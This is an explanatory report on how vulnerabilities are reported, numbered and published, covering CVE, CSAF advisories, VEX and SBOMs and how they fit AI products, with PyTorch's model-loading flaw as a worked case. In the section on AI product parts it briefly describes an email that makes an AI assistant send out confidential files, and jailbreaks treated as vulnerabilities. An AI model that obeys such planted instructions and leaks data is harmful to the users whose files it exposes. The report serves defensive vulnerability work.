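# Machine-readable security advisories and vulnerability management for AI systems

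## How a software vulnerability gets reported, numbered and published

A security advisory is a published notice of which products a vulnerability affects and what their users should do about it. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone read data they have no right to see (a loss of confidentiality), alter data (integrity) or put a system out of action (availability). Vendors traditionally write advisories for people to read, as web pages and emails. A machine-readable advisory puts the same facts in fixed fields, so that a program can compare them with an organisation's inventory of products and flag the matches. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is an open standard for such advisories. AI products contain vulnerabilities too, and the people who run them depend on the same process of reporting, numbering and publishing. Engineers designed that process for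 software that customers install and update themselves, which describes only some parts of an AI product.

### From a private report to a patch

Ordinary software vulnerabilities follow a fairly settled route to the people who have to patch them. On 27 May 2026, for example, SingCERT (2026), Singapore's computer emergency response team, listed a vulnerability in Unbound in its security bulletin as CVE-2026-42960. Unbound is a DNS resolver, a program that looks up the numerical address behind a name such as a website's. An attacker who managed to forge part of a reply could get versions up to 1.25.0 to store false addresses. Version 1.25.1 ignores them.

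The person who finds a vulnerability may be an outside researcher, a customer or one of the vendor's own engineers. (The vendor is whoever makes or maintains the product, including an unpaid open-source project.) The finder privately sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce the weakness, because publishing it before a fix exists would mostly help attackers. The two then agree on a date for going public and on an embargo, meaning that neither publishes before then. This process is called coordinated disclosure. If the vendor does not answer, or if many vendors ship the same vulnerable code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass messages among the parties. The parties decide how long the embargo lasts, since the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which issues the numbers, prescribes no disclosure policy.

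The vendor reproduces the problem and writes a fix. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix from a mitigation. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation leaves the code in place and makes it harder to exploit, for instance by filtering traffic.

Meanwhile, the vulnerability gets a CVE ID, a shared identifier made up of a year and a serial number. The ID comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE IDs within a stated scope. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign the ID. It should do so if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability and expects the vulnerability to become public, and it must then give the ID to whoever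 reported the problem.

On the agreed day, the vendor releases the new version and publishes its advisory. The CNA must publish the CVE Record, the structured entry that goes with the number, within 72 hours. The record must name at least one product that the vulnerability affects or may affect, give the vulnerability's type or cause, describe it in English, and link to a public source other than the record itself. The rules recommend listing the fixed versions but do not require it. A valid CVE Record can therefore omit the version an administrator needs to install, which is why people still act on the advisory.

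The administrator learns of CVE-2026-42960 from a bulletin, the vendor's mailing list or a scanning program, checks which version of Unbound the servers run, then tests and installs version 1.25.1. Attackers can read the same notice on the same day, so the servers are usually most exposed between publication and patching.

### Who does what in the CVE Program

The CVE Program issued its first IDs in 1999. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is its sole sponsor, and MITRE, a non-profit research company, runs it. The program had 502 CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). CNAs include software vendors, open-source foundations, security researchers and national response teams.

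A Root is an organisation that recruits, trains and supervises CNAs. The CVE Program has two Top-Level Roots, CISA and MITRE, which report to the program's Board. Roots such as Google, Red Hat and Japan's JPCERT/CC rank below them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became a Root under MITRE in November 2025 and supervised 20 CNAs by August 2026. It is also seeking top-level status, and in April one of its officials hoped to have it "in 2026 or early 2027", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026).

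Many vendors are not CNAs, and some that are refuse to assign an ID. The program has CNAs of last resort for these cases. If a vulnerability is already public and the best-placed CNA declines to assign an ID or does not reply within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root directs a CNA of last resort, or another CNA with a suitable scope, to assign an ID within another 72 hours. MITRE, which operates one of the CNAs of last resort, asks the requester to identify what the vulnerability affects, categorise it, and express a good-faith belief that it is valid and new. The finder, not MITRE, remains responsible for dealing with the vendor. MITRE also works "breadth-first", assigning IDs without always adding severity scores and weakness types, because these take a lot of effort for an outsider to the product to work out. A vulnerability in a small project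 without a security team may therefore get an ID but little other information.

Vendors often refuse to assign an ID if they use a "bug bar", a risk threshold below which they assign none. The finder can dispute the refusal, and if the dispute is valid, MITRE can assign the ID without the vendor's agreement.

The CVE list is separate from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. NIST enriches CVE Records by adding severity scores, standardised product names and weakness types. It enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, and has since become more selective because it could not keep up. When US security regulations require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take that to mean the ones in the NVD, as Spring and colleagues point out. Every NVD entry needs a CVE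 ID, so on that reading, federal civilian agencies have no duty to patch a vulnerability without one.

### Telling the urgent from the rest

A CVE ID names a vulnerability and does not rank it. Other schemes, from several different organisations, help with the ranking:

- CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a catalogue of types of mistake, such as the buffer overflow, and any number of CVE IDs can be examples of one type.
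- CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, produces a severity score from 0 to 10 out of factors such as how complex the attack is and what privileges the attacker needs; 7.0 and above is "high" and 9.0 and above is "critical".
- EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, is a forecast of the probability that someone will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days.
- KEV, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, is CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used.
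- SSVC, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, is a decision method in which an organisation answers a few questions, for example whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability yet, and arrives at an action instead of a score.

CISA also adds some of this information, including SSVC answers, to CVE Records after publication through a project called Vulnrichment. Radical Notion's *CNA vs Root vs ADP* describes the project.

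Severity alone is a poor guide to what to patch first. The research organisation Epoch AI sorts CVE Records by CVSS band, and the monthly figures in its *Cyber vulnerabilities* show that 53,500 of the 106,057 records from January to November 2026, about half, are high or critical. According to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security company VulnCheck puts the share that is exploited at a steady 1.4% or so. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities is shorter still, because CISA requires reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions in the year to 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025.

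### Why prose advisories stopped scaling

The CVE Program numbered about 1,500 vulnerabilities in 1999, and its list had reached some 140,000 entries by August 2020, according to Spring and colleagues. Epoch AI's figures show 106,057 new entries in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. Other counts differ slightly (Cornelißen gives two for mid-November, 100,222 and 97,664), but all show the annual total more than doubling, largely because people now use AI to search for vulnerabilities. November alone brought 17,223 records, or 574 a day, which would take an administrator about nine and a half hours a day to review at one minute each.

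Most of that reading would concern products the administrator's organisation does not own. Picking out the relevant notices is tedious work that a computer should do, but prose makes it hard to automate. SingCERT's bulletins are tables with columns for the number, a description, the score and a link, and the version information is part of the description. In the bulletin of 8 July, the entry for the web platform ColdFusion gives the affected versions as "versions 2025.9, 2023.20 and earlier". In the bulletin of 8 April, the entry for PraisonAI, a framework for building teams of AI agents, gives them as "prior to version 1.5.90". ColdFusion 2025.9 and 2023.20 are therefore among the vulnerable versions, but PraisonAI 1.5.90 is not. A careful person will interpret both wordings correctly, and a language model usually will too, but a company that patches thousands of machines based on the answer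 would rather have the vendor's own statement in a form that needs no interpretation.

Matching software to known vulnerabilities is trivial when the data are clean. Spring and colleagues give the example of a scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server on a machine. A simple lookup links that version to CVE-2017-9788, and the administrator knows to upgrade. They conclude that CVE IDs drive what organisations patch more than vulnerabilities themselves do.

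The lookup works only if the organisation knows what software it runs, which is hard to establish because products contain other people's code. When several products are vulnerable because they share the same code, the CVE Program's rules allow only one CVE ID for all of them. One ID for a small library can therefore apply to hundreds of products, and an administrator who has never heard of the library may have a dozen copies of it. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product, helps the administrator find those copies. It also produces false alarms, since a product can contain a vulnerable library without running the vulnerable part. Vendors can address these by using the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) to state, in machine-readable form, whether a given vulnerability affects a given product.

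### The parts of an AI product

This process assumes that a product has a version number and that its users can install the next version. An AI assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's files and can send emails for them has at least seven parts. These parts differ in who can change them and in whether the users (here, the company) have a copy.

| Part | What it is | Who can change it | Do users hold a copy? |
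|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model | The developer; with a downloadable model, also anyone who has the file and trains it further | Yes, if the model is downloadable; otherwise no |
| Framework | The software that loads, trains or runs the model, such as PyTorch | Its maintainers, through new versions | Yes, if they run the model themselves |
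| Serving code | The program that passes requests to the model and returns its answers | The product's vendor or, for open-source code, whoever runs it | Only if they run it themselves |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's text | Whoever builds or configures the product, at any time and without a new release | Usually not, unless the product is open source or they wrote it |
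| Tools | Programs the model can call, for example to send an email or run code | Each tool's maintainer, often a third party | Yes for tools on their own machines, no for remote ones |
| Retrieved data | Files, emails and web pages that the product fetches and adds to the model's input | Anyone who can write to the source, including a stranger who sends an email | Of their own files, yes; of outside pages, no |
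| Hosting | The machines and settings on which the rest runs | The vendor for a hosted service; otherwise the users | Only if they host it themselves |

The framework, the serving code and the tools are ordinary software, and the existing system can handle their vulnerabilities. In 2020, Spring and colleagues saw no difficulty with coding mistakes in machine-learning libraries, and cited a CVE ID for a buffer overflow in Google's TensorFlow framework. The PraisonAI entry in SingCERT's April bulletin describes a similarly conventional flaw. Attackers could escape the sandbox, which confines the code an agent runs, and execute commands on the underlying machine. Version 1.5.90 fixes the flaw.

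Even an entry for a tool can lack a version number for a scanner to look up. CISA's *Vulnerability Summary for the Week of November 24, 2025* (2025) includes CVE-2025-35028, a vulnerability in HexStrike AI, a server that offers AI agents a set of hacking tools. An argument that began with a semicolon could make the server run an attacker's command, typically with full control of the machine. The entry identifies the vulnerable code by a September 2025 commit (a snapshot of the source files) instead of a version number.

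The other parts are less like installed software. People copy, compress, retrain and rename weights, and the result may not carry a version that can be traced to the original. A vendor can rewrite a system prompt overnight without telling anyone. Retrieved data, such as a harmful email, has no vendor in the usual sense to issue a patch. Hosting affects every row of the table. A hosted service runs on the vendor's machines, so the vendor can change nearly everything without the user doing anything, and the user has nothing to scan. One response is to widen the inventory with an AIBOM, which extends an SBOM to models, datasets, prompts and tools, so that an organisation at least has a list of what its AI products contain.

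The CVE Program's rules do not let a CNA use the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an ID, and they mention artificial intelligence and cloud services by name. The CNA must still find a vulnerability, though, and many problems with AI systems fit only the wider term "flaw", which covers any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy. If a stranger's email can make an AI assistant send out confidential files, that is both a flaw and a vulnerability. If a user talks the same assistant into writing abuse that its developer trained it to refuse, that is also a flaw, but a CNA could reasonably decline to number it because no data has leaked and no system has gone down.

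## What a CSAF advisory contains and how it reaches its readers

A CSAF advisory is a text file in JSON, a notation that stores data as named fields. The current version of the standard is *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.0*, which the standards body OASIS approved in November 2022 to replace an older XML format. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC adopted it as ISO/IEC 20153 in May 2025 (OASIS, 2025).

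The definitions in the standard are broad enough to cover almost anything an AI company ships. A product is "any deliverable" that "can be referred to with a name", whatever its licence and however customers obtain it, so a file of model weights qualifies. A vulnerability is "functional behavior of a product or service" that violates a security policy, whether "implicit or explicit". This is looser than a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, because it depends on what the vendor counts as security policy. A developer whose security policy says "the model must refuse to write malware" could publish a jailbreak as a vulnerability, while a competitor that treats the same rule as content moderation would have no reason to. The practical question is whether the advisory's fields let a vendor identify an AI product precisely and tell its users how to respond.

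The fragments below come from an advisory by an invented vendor, Example Networks, which sells an office router called Gateway. Gateway 4.2 contains Unbound 1.25.0, the DNS resolver with the vulnerability CVE-2026-42960.

### The header

A CSAF file has up to three parts: a header called `document`, a `product_tree` and a list of `vulnerabilities`. The header identifies the advisory and its publisher:

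```json
"document": {
  "category": "csaf_security_advisory",
  "csaf_version": "2.0",
  "publisher": { "category": "vendor", "name": "Example Networks" },
  "title": "Forged DNS replies can mislead Gateway routers",
  "tracking": {
    "id": "EN-2026-014",
    "version": "1.0.0",
    "status": "final",
    "initial_release_date": "2026-05-28T09:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

A real header also needs the date of the current release, a revision history and a namespace, which is a web address the publisher controls. The namespace and the `id` together uniquely identify the advisory, so two vendors can both number an advisory 14.

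Only the header of a CSAF file is compulsory, but OASIS admits that a file with only the required fields is not useful to anyone. It therefore defines five profiles, each with its own list of extra required fields, and the publisher picks one in `category`. The security advisory profile requires a product tree and, for each vulnerability, a note describing it and the status of each product. The VEX profile has stricter rules about status. The informational profile is for problems that are not vulnerabilities, such as a misconfiguration. Publishers who use it must leave out the vulnerabilities section, and readers must assume that the problem applies to every product in the file. The other two profiles are a basic one and one for responses to security incidents.

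The standard's publisher categories are vendor, coordinator, discoverer, translator, user and "other", so a researcher or a national response team can issue a valid advisory about someone else's product.

The advisory's version number also helps with automation. Publishers can count 1, 2, 3 or use a three-part number like the one above. In a three-part number, the first part must go up whenever readers need to check their inventory again, for example because another product turns out to be vulnerable. A spelling correction changes only the last part, so a program can skip the check. The `status` is `draft`, `interim` or `final`, where `interim` means readers should expect rapid updates and fetch the file more often.

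### The product tree

The product tree names every product that the rest of the advisory mentions. It usually has nested branches, and OASIS recommends the order vendor, product name, version:

```json
"branches": [{
  "category": "vendor", "name": "Example Networks",
  "branches": [{
    "category": "product_name", "name": "Gateway",
    "branches": [{
      "category": "product_version", "name": "4.2",
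      "product": {
        "product_id": "GW-4.2",
        "name": "Example Networks Gateway 4.2",
        "product_identification_helper": {
          "cpe": "cpe:2.3:o:example_networks:gateway:4.2:*:*:*:*:*:*:*"
        }
      }
    }]
  }]
}]
```

The vendor uses the label `GW-4.2` only within this file, to refer to the product without repeating its name. CSAF defines twelve kinds of branch, including one for the host name of a system or service, which a vendor might use for a hosted product.

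A branch can hold one exact version or a range. OASIS prefers a list of exact versions, because a program then only has to check whether two strings are identical. Where a list is impractical, the vendor can write the range in a notation called vers, which includes the numbering scheme as well as the limits. For example, SingCERT's "prior to version 1.5.90" for PraisonAI becomes `vers:pypi/<1.5.90`, where `pypi` stands for the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python packages. A program that applies Python's numbering rules can work out which releases fall below the limit. The standard also allows a bare `<1.5.90` as a fallback, but OASIS warns that tools can hardly ever interpret it reliably.

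The `product_identification_helper` gives programs something better than a display name to search for. Eight kinds of identifier are available, among them serial numbers, model numbers (of hardware) and links to an SBOM. For software, three matter most:

- Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is a naming scheme with fixed slots for vendor, product, version and several other attributes. CPE names are the standardised product names that NIST adds to CVE Records.
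- A package URL (PURL) builds a name out of the place where people get the package, as in `pkg:pypi/praisonai@1.5.90`. Anyone who knows where the package came from can write it without asking a registry for a name.
- A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the hash matches and the filename does not, OASIS tells users to trust the hash.

A hash can identify a file of weights exactly, though a retrained or compressed copy has a different one.

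Relationships tie products together. Example Networks can define Unbound 1.25.0 as a product of its own, with the ID `UNBOUND-1.25.0`, and then record that it comes with the router:

```json
"relationships": [{
  "category": "default_component_of",
  "product_reference": "UNBOUND-1.25.0",
  "relates_to_product_reference": "GW-4.2",
  "full_product_name": {
    "product_id": "GW-4.2-UNBOUND",
    "name": "Unbound 1.25.0 in Example Networks Gateway 4.2"
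  }
}]
```

When Unbound is combined with another product, the combination gets its own product ID, and the vendor can give it a different status from Unbound alone. Other relationship categories cover optional and external components, and software installed on or alongside another product. An AI vendor could use the same mechanism to record that a framework is vulnerable only when combined with a particular serving program.

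### The vulnerabilities section

Each entry in this section connects one vulnerability to the products in the tree:

```json
"vulnerabilities": [{
  "cve": "CVE-2026-42960",
  "notes": [{
    "category": "description",
    "text": "Forged replies can make the router store false addresses."
  }],
  "product_status": {
    "known_affected": ["GW-4.2"],
    "fixed": ["GW-4.3"]
  },
  "remediations": [{
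    "category": "vendor_fix",
    "details": "Install Gateway 4.3.",
    "product_ids": ["GW-4.2"],
    "restart_required": { "category": "machine" }
  }]
}]
```

The `cve` field is optional, so a flaw in an AI product can have a CSAF advisory even if no CNA will assign it a CVE ID. The vendor can put another tracking number, such as a bug report number, in the `ids` field. However, tools that match advisories on CVE IDs alone will miss such an advisory.

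A CSAF advisory records product status in eight lists. Three are for vulnerable versions (first affected, known affected and last affected) and two are for repaired versions (first fixed and fixed). The other three are for unaffected versions, versions under investigation and versions the vendor recommends installing. A file fails validation if it lists the same version as both vulnerable and repaired.

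Each severity score applies to named products, since a vulnerability in a shared library can be serious in one product and trivial in another. CSAF 2.0 has score fields only for CVSS versions 2 and 3. Publishers use separate `threats` entries to describe in prose whether attackers are using the vulnerability, what harm it can do and who the targets are. They can also record in another field that a vendor disputes the report.

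The instructions to users sit under `remediations`, in one of five categories:

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `workaround` | A configuration or way of deploying the product that avoids exposure |
| `mitigation` | A measure that reduces the risk without removing the vulnerability |
| `vendor_fix` | An official fix, which readers may take to be complete unless the vendor notes otherwise |
| `none_available` | No remedy exists at present |
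| `no_fix_planned` | The vendor does not intend to fix it, often because the product is obsolete |

A program can sort these categories without reading the prose next to them. It can also identify whether installing the fix requires restarting one component, a whole machine or everything connected to it, which may determine whether an administrator patches during working hours or waits until the weekend. It cannot carry out the remedy, because the instruction itself ("Install Gateway 4.3") is free text.

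### VEX statements

NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that organised early work on SBOMs, proposed VEX so that customers would not have to investigate vulnerable components that an attacker cannot exploit. A VEX statement can be about a finished product or a single component, according to CISA's *Minimum Requirements for VEX* (2023).

VEX has four statuses. In the CSAF profile, two of them oblige the author to add something:

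| Status | CSAF list | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | `known_not_affected` | A reason, as a standard label or in prose |
| Affected | `known_affected` | An action for the user, though "no fix planned" is acceptable |
| Fixed | `fixed` | Nothing |
| Under investigation | `under_investigation` | Nothing yet; the result should follow in a later version of the file |

Every statement also needs a description of the vulnerability and a CVE ID or other tracking number. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) adds that a VEX document in any format must identify its author, the author's role and the time of writing. Readers need the time because a status can go out of date, and the author and role because a vendor's "not affected" deserves more weight than a stranger's.

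The five standard reasons for "not affected" are these:

- `component_not_present`: the product does not contain the vulnerable component at all.
- `vulnerable_code_not_present`: the component is there, but the vulnerable part of its code is not, perhaps because the vendor left it out when compiling.
- `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path`: the code is there, but the product can never run it.
- `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary`: the product uses the code in a way that gives an attacker no means of mounting an attack.
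- `inline_mitigations_already_exist`: protections built into the product stop an attacker from exploiting the vulnerability.

Suppose Example Networks also sells a network switch that contains Unbound but can never run it. Its VEX statement would include:

```json
"product_status": { "known_not_affected": ["SW-2.0"] },
"flags": [{
  "label": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
  "product_ids": ["SW-2.0"]
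}]
```

A customer with a good SBOM can check whether a component is present. Claims about whether the vulnerable code can run, or whether an attacker can control it, are much harder to check from outside, and customers mostly take the vendor's word for them. These claims are also harder for the vendor to get right when the product includes an AI agent that writes and runs code. OASIS requires the vulnerable code to be unreachable even in unanticipated product states, and an agent may well call a library function that the vendor's engineers never used.

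### Matching an advisory to an SBOM

An SBOM for the Gateway router might contain this entry for Unbound:

```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "unbound",
  "version": "1.25.0",
  "purl": "pkg:generic/unbound@1.25.0"
}
```

When a new advisory about Unbound arrives, a matching program searches its stored SBOMs for the PURLs, CPE names or hashes in the advisory's product tree. If it finds the package, it compares the versions, then looks up the matching product ID from the tree in the advisory's status lists. If the ID is under `known_affected`, the program raises an alert and attaches the remediation. If a VEX statement from Example Networks lists the same component in the same router as not affected, the program can withdraw the alert.

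In practice, inconsistent names cause much of the trouble. The same resolver can appear as `pkg:generic/unbound` in the router's SBOM, as `pkg:deb/debian/unbound` in the inventory of a Debian Linux server, and under the vendor name `nlnetlabs` in a CPE name. A program that only compares strings will treat these as three unrelated products. Somebody has to maintain a table of equivalent names, which goes out of date when a company changes its name or a project moves.

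Version numbers can mislead even when the names match. Linux distributions commonly copy a security fix into the older release they already ship instead of upgrading to the new one. Debian 12 ships Unbound 1.17.1, which falls within the range "up to 1.25.0" whether or not Debian has fixed it. Only the suffix Debian adds to the version number shows whether the package includes the fix, so an administrator needs Debian's own statement about the package. Numbering schemes also order pre-releases differently, so a vers range begins with the scheme's name.

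An advisory may also lack an identifier, because the `product_identification_helper` is optional. A vendor can publish a valid CSAF file that names the product only in words. The matching program must then infer the product from text such as "Example Networks Gateway 4.2", much as it would with a web page.

All these failures can cause false alarms or missed alerts, and missed alerts are worse because nobody notices them. A product that an advisory doesn't list isn't necessarily safe, because the vendor may not have examined it. Advisories therefore need explicit "not affected" and "under investigation" statuses.

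### Finding, fetching and checking advisories

Each publisher puts its CSAF files on its own website, and there is no central database. Programs find the files through `provider-metadata.json`, which gives the publisher's name, the location of its advisories and the keys it signs them with.

A program that knows only the vendor's domain looks for the metadata file at a fixed path that OASIS reserves for it on the vendor's site. It also checks `security.txt`, a file that lists an organisation's security contacts and can link to the metadata. If both attempts fail, the program tries a standard subdomain.

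The metadata leads to the advisories in two ways. The publisher can offer feeds in the ROLIE format, where each entry links to an advisory, its hash and its signature. It can also keep the advisories in one folder per year, with a list of recent changes, newest first, so that a program can download only what is new. OASIS recommends using the feed if both exist.

Publishers can mark an advisory with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how far recipients may share information. Anyone must be able to download an advisory labelled white without logging in. Advisories labelled amber or red require access control, which lets a vendor warn selected customers or partners while an embargo is in force.

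OASIS defines three levels of publisher. A "CSAF publisher" makes valid files available over an encrypted connection. A "CSAF provider" also supplies the metadata and a feed or folder structure, so that programs can collect the files automatically. A "CSAF trusted provider" adds hashes and digital signatures. A signature lets readers confirm who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are accurate.

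Collecting advisories from hundreds of websites is tedious, so OASIS also provides for listers, which publish directories of providers, and aggregators, which keep copies of the advisories. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) runs an aggregator. Aggregators do not have to be complete. OASIS discourages them from copying one another, because an old file recently collected from a second-hand source can look newer than it is.

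Before publishing or using a file, people can run it through a validator, a program that checks it against the standard. There are three levels:

- A basic validator checks the structure and runs the mandatory tests. It catches contradictory statuses, for example, and references to products that the tree does not define.
- An extended validator adds optional tests for things such as vulnerable products without a remediation.
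- A full validator adds informative tests, which point out version ranges, broken links, missing CVE IDs and even spelling mistakes.

None of the tests can verify that the content is true. OASIS leaves publishers and readers to check, for example, that the stated weakness type fits the vulnerability. If Example Networks wrongly listed its switch as not affected, the file would still pass every test, and the customer's program would suppress a genuine alert.

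### How CSAF compares with other formats

CSAF suits vendors with many products and a team to write advisories. The maintainers of a small open-source package often need much less than CSAF offers. An administrator who scans Python AI software is at least as likely to see the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format as CSAF. OpenVEX and CycloneDX VEX carry VEX statements without the rest of a CSAF advisory.

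| Format | Who usually writes it | What it can express | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Record | The CNA that assigned the ID; others can add to it | The vulnerability's identity, description and affected products, often with a score | A standard field for why a product is unaffected |
| CSAF | Vendors, national response teams and other coordinators | Products and their relationships, status, scores, remedies and VEX reasons | Simplicity |
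| OSV | Open-source ecosystems and databases, such as GitHub's | Exact package versions, or the code changes that introduced and fixed the vulnerability | A "not affected" status for products that use the package |
| OpenVEX | Software suppliers, open-source projects or third parties | The four VEX statuses and the same five reasons as CSAF | Scores and structured remedies |
| CycloneDX VEX | Usually the supplier that writes the SBOM | Vulnerability status next to the component list, with its own set of reasons and planned responses | The advisory's full publication record |

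OSV works well for checking a list of packages. Its version ranges follow the numbering rules of each package ecosystem or the history of the source code, so a scanner has less to interpret. But a vendor that builds an AI assistant on a vulnerable package cannot use the package's OSV record to tell customers that the assistant is unaffected, and needs a VEX statement instead.

Translating between the VEX formats can lose information. For example, one of the reasons CycloneDX provides is that the vulnerability requires a particular configuration, and none of CSAF's five labels is an exact equivalent. A converter has to choose the nearest label or use prose instead.

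### Product status inside CVE Records

Many people look up a CVE ID and never see the advisories of the vendors whose products contain the vulnerable code. The CVE Program has been testing a way to reach these readers. A CVE Record consists of separately owned blocks called containers. The CNA that published the ID owns the main one, and nobody else is supposed to modify it (CVE Program, 2024). Other organisations can add their own containers, with scores, product lists and similar information, if the program makes them Authorized Data Publishers (ADPs).

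In the CVE Program's *Supplier ADP (SADP) Pilot*, vendors use such containers to record how a vulnerability in someone else's code affects their products. For CVE-2026-42960, the main container covers Unbound, and a vendor like Example Networks could add one about its routers. The pilot moved from test data to the official CVE List on 1 April 2026 and was due to end on 31 July. Its listed participants include Microsoft, Red Hat, Oracle, Siemens, Cisco and HeroDevs, which supports old open-source software. A participant can enter product status directly or link to a separate file, such as a CSAF VEX document, but the program had not settled the format of the link.

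A vendor's container may disagree with the main one. The program calls this "expected and desirable" to some extent, because the same library can be more or less dangerous depending on the product that contains it. Vendors may not use a container to hide a dispute over whether the vulnerability exists. They must raise it through the program's dispute process.

Siemens' *Increasing Vulnerability Transparency with Supplier-ADP* describes the company's first use of the system, for CVE-2025-2884. This is a vulnerability in the reference code for TPM 2.0, a standard for security modules that store encryption keys, and some Siemens products inherit it. Siemens had already published an advisory, but people who rely on the CVE website might not have read it. Now that the information is in the CVE Record, Siemens expects scanners to find more of its vulnerable products. VEX was also meant to reduce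 the work wasted on false alarms, but Siemens expects fewer of those only once it adds the products that are not affected.

The pilot's organisers list open questions that include whether scanners will use the data, how to measure success, and how to remove the added data if the pilot fails. They planned to review public feedback from August 2026 before deciding on next steps. The system could suit AI products well, since many vendors build on the same few frameworks, but the pilot accepts only suppliers that are already CNAs.

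### Who publishes CSAF, and what version 2.1 changes

Most of the prominent CSAF publishers sell business software or industrial equipment. Cisco, Microsoft, Red Hat, SUSE and Siemens all publish advisories in the format. CISA publishes them for industrial control systems, operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment) and medical devices, according to its *Transforming Vulnerability Management*. More than 250 people attended a CVE Program workshop in October 2025. According to the program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), they discussed CSAF adoption, VEX and the choice between PURL and CPE, and asked for better data quality and more machine-readable information.

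OASIS is working on a successor to version 2.0. The first draft, *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025), expands the scoring section to include CVSS version 4, EPSS forecasts and SSVC decisions. It adds fields for the date someone first exploited the vulnerability and for the licence covering the advisory's text. It also adds profiles for withdrawn and replaced advisories. A publisher must give a reason for withdrawing an advisory and must link a replaced one to its successor, so that programs do not keep acting on a mistake. The draft also includes rules for moving from 2.0 to 2.1 while both versions are in use.

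The second draft, OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2026), is dated 25 February 2026, and OASIS (2026) invited public comments on it until 7 April. The draft then needed the committee's approval and a further vote to become an OASIS Standard. It is unclear whether either had happened by December 2026, so a buyer who wants an approved standard should ask suppliers for version 2.0.

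The first 2.1 draft has no profiles or identifiers specific to AI. A vendor would have to describe a model with the same eight kinds of identifier as any other product. The committee's priorities in early 2026, listed in an agenda from OASIS (2026), included a mechanism for extensions and better support for cloud-native applications but no item about AI. Extensions could give AI vendors fields for details such as a model's parent or the data used to retrain it, but vendors and toolmakers would first have to agree on what those fields mean.

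## PyTorch's model-loading vulnerability written as an advisory

Many AI products are built on PyTorch, whose `torch.load` function opens saved models. Some model files can run code on the machine that opens them, so PyTorch offers an option, `weights_only=True`, that restricts loading to the weights and a few simple kinds of data. In April 2025, PyTorch disclosed that a malicious file could run an attacker's code even with this option on. The existing advisory system is best at handling vulnerabilities in versioned packages with fixes, such as this one (CVE-2025-32434), but it handles the model files that deliver the attack much less well.

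### The published facts

Ji'an Zhou found the vulnerability, and PyTorch published its advisory on 18 April 2025. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) reproduces the text. GitHub, which acted as the CNA, published the CVE Record within half an hour of the advisory. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) combines that record with later additions, and the two sources agree on the versions:

| Item | Published value |
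|---|---|
| Affected versions | All before 2.6.0 |
| Fixed version | 2.6.0 |
| Weakness type | CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data |
| Severity | 9.3 from GitHub (CVSS 4.0) and 9.8 from NIST (CVSS 3.1), both critical |
| CISA's SSVC answers | No known exploitation, automatable, total technical impact |
| Dates | ID reserved on 8 April 2025, record published on 18 April 2025 |

Zhou wrote the advisory's text in the first person, in only a few lines. Zhou points out that PyTorch's own documentation treated `weights_only=True` as safe, so people were relying on it for protection. The text includes no workaround.

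Despite the critical scores, there is little sign that attackers have used the vulnerability. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives an EPSS forecast of 1.2%, and CISA has not added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

An administrator matching these facts to an inventory will find three names for one product. The CVE Record gives both the vendor and the product as `pytorch`, NIST's CPE name gives the vendor as `linuxfoundation`, and the package on the Python Package Index is called `torch`. Debian's long-term support team also released a separate PyTorch update, DLA-4389-1, and a link to it was added to the CVE Record in December 2025. As with Unbound, the version number alone may not show whether a Debian package has the fix.

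### Why a model file can contain code

PyTorch's traditional model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and some of the instructions call functions by name, because different kinds of object may need different functions to rebuild them. This also lets whoever made the file choose which functions run on the machine that loads it, so loading a stranger's pickle file is much like running a stranger's program.

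The `weights_only=True` option replaces the general pickle reader with a restricted one that allows only the functions and types that weights normally need. The restricted reader still follows instructions that an attacker may have written, so a gap in the restriction, such as CVE-2025-32434, makes it unsafe.

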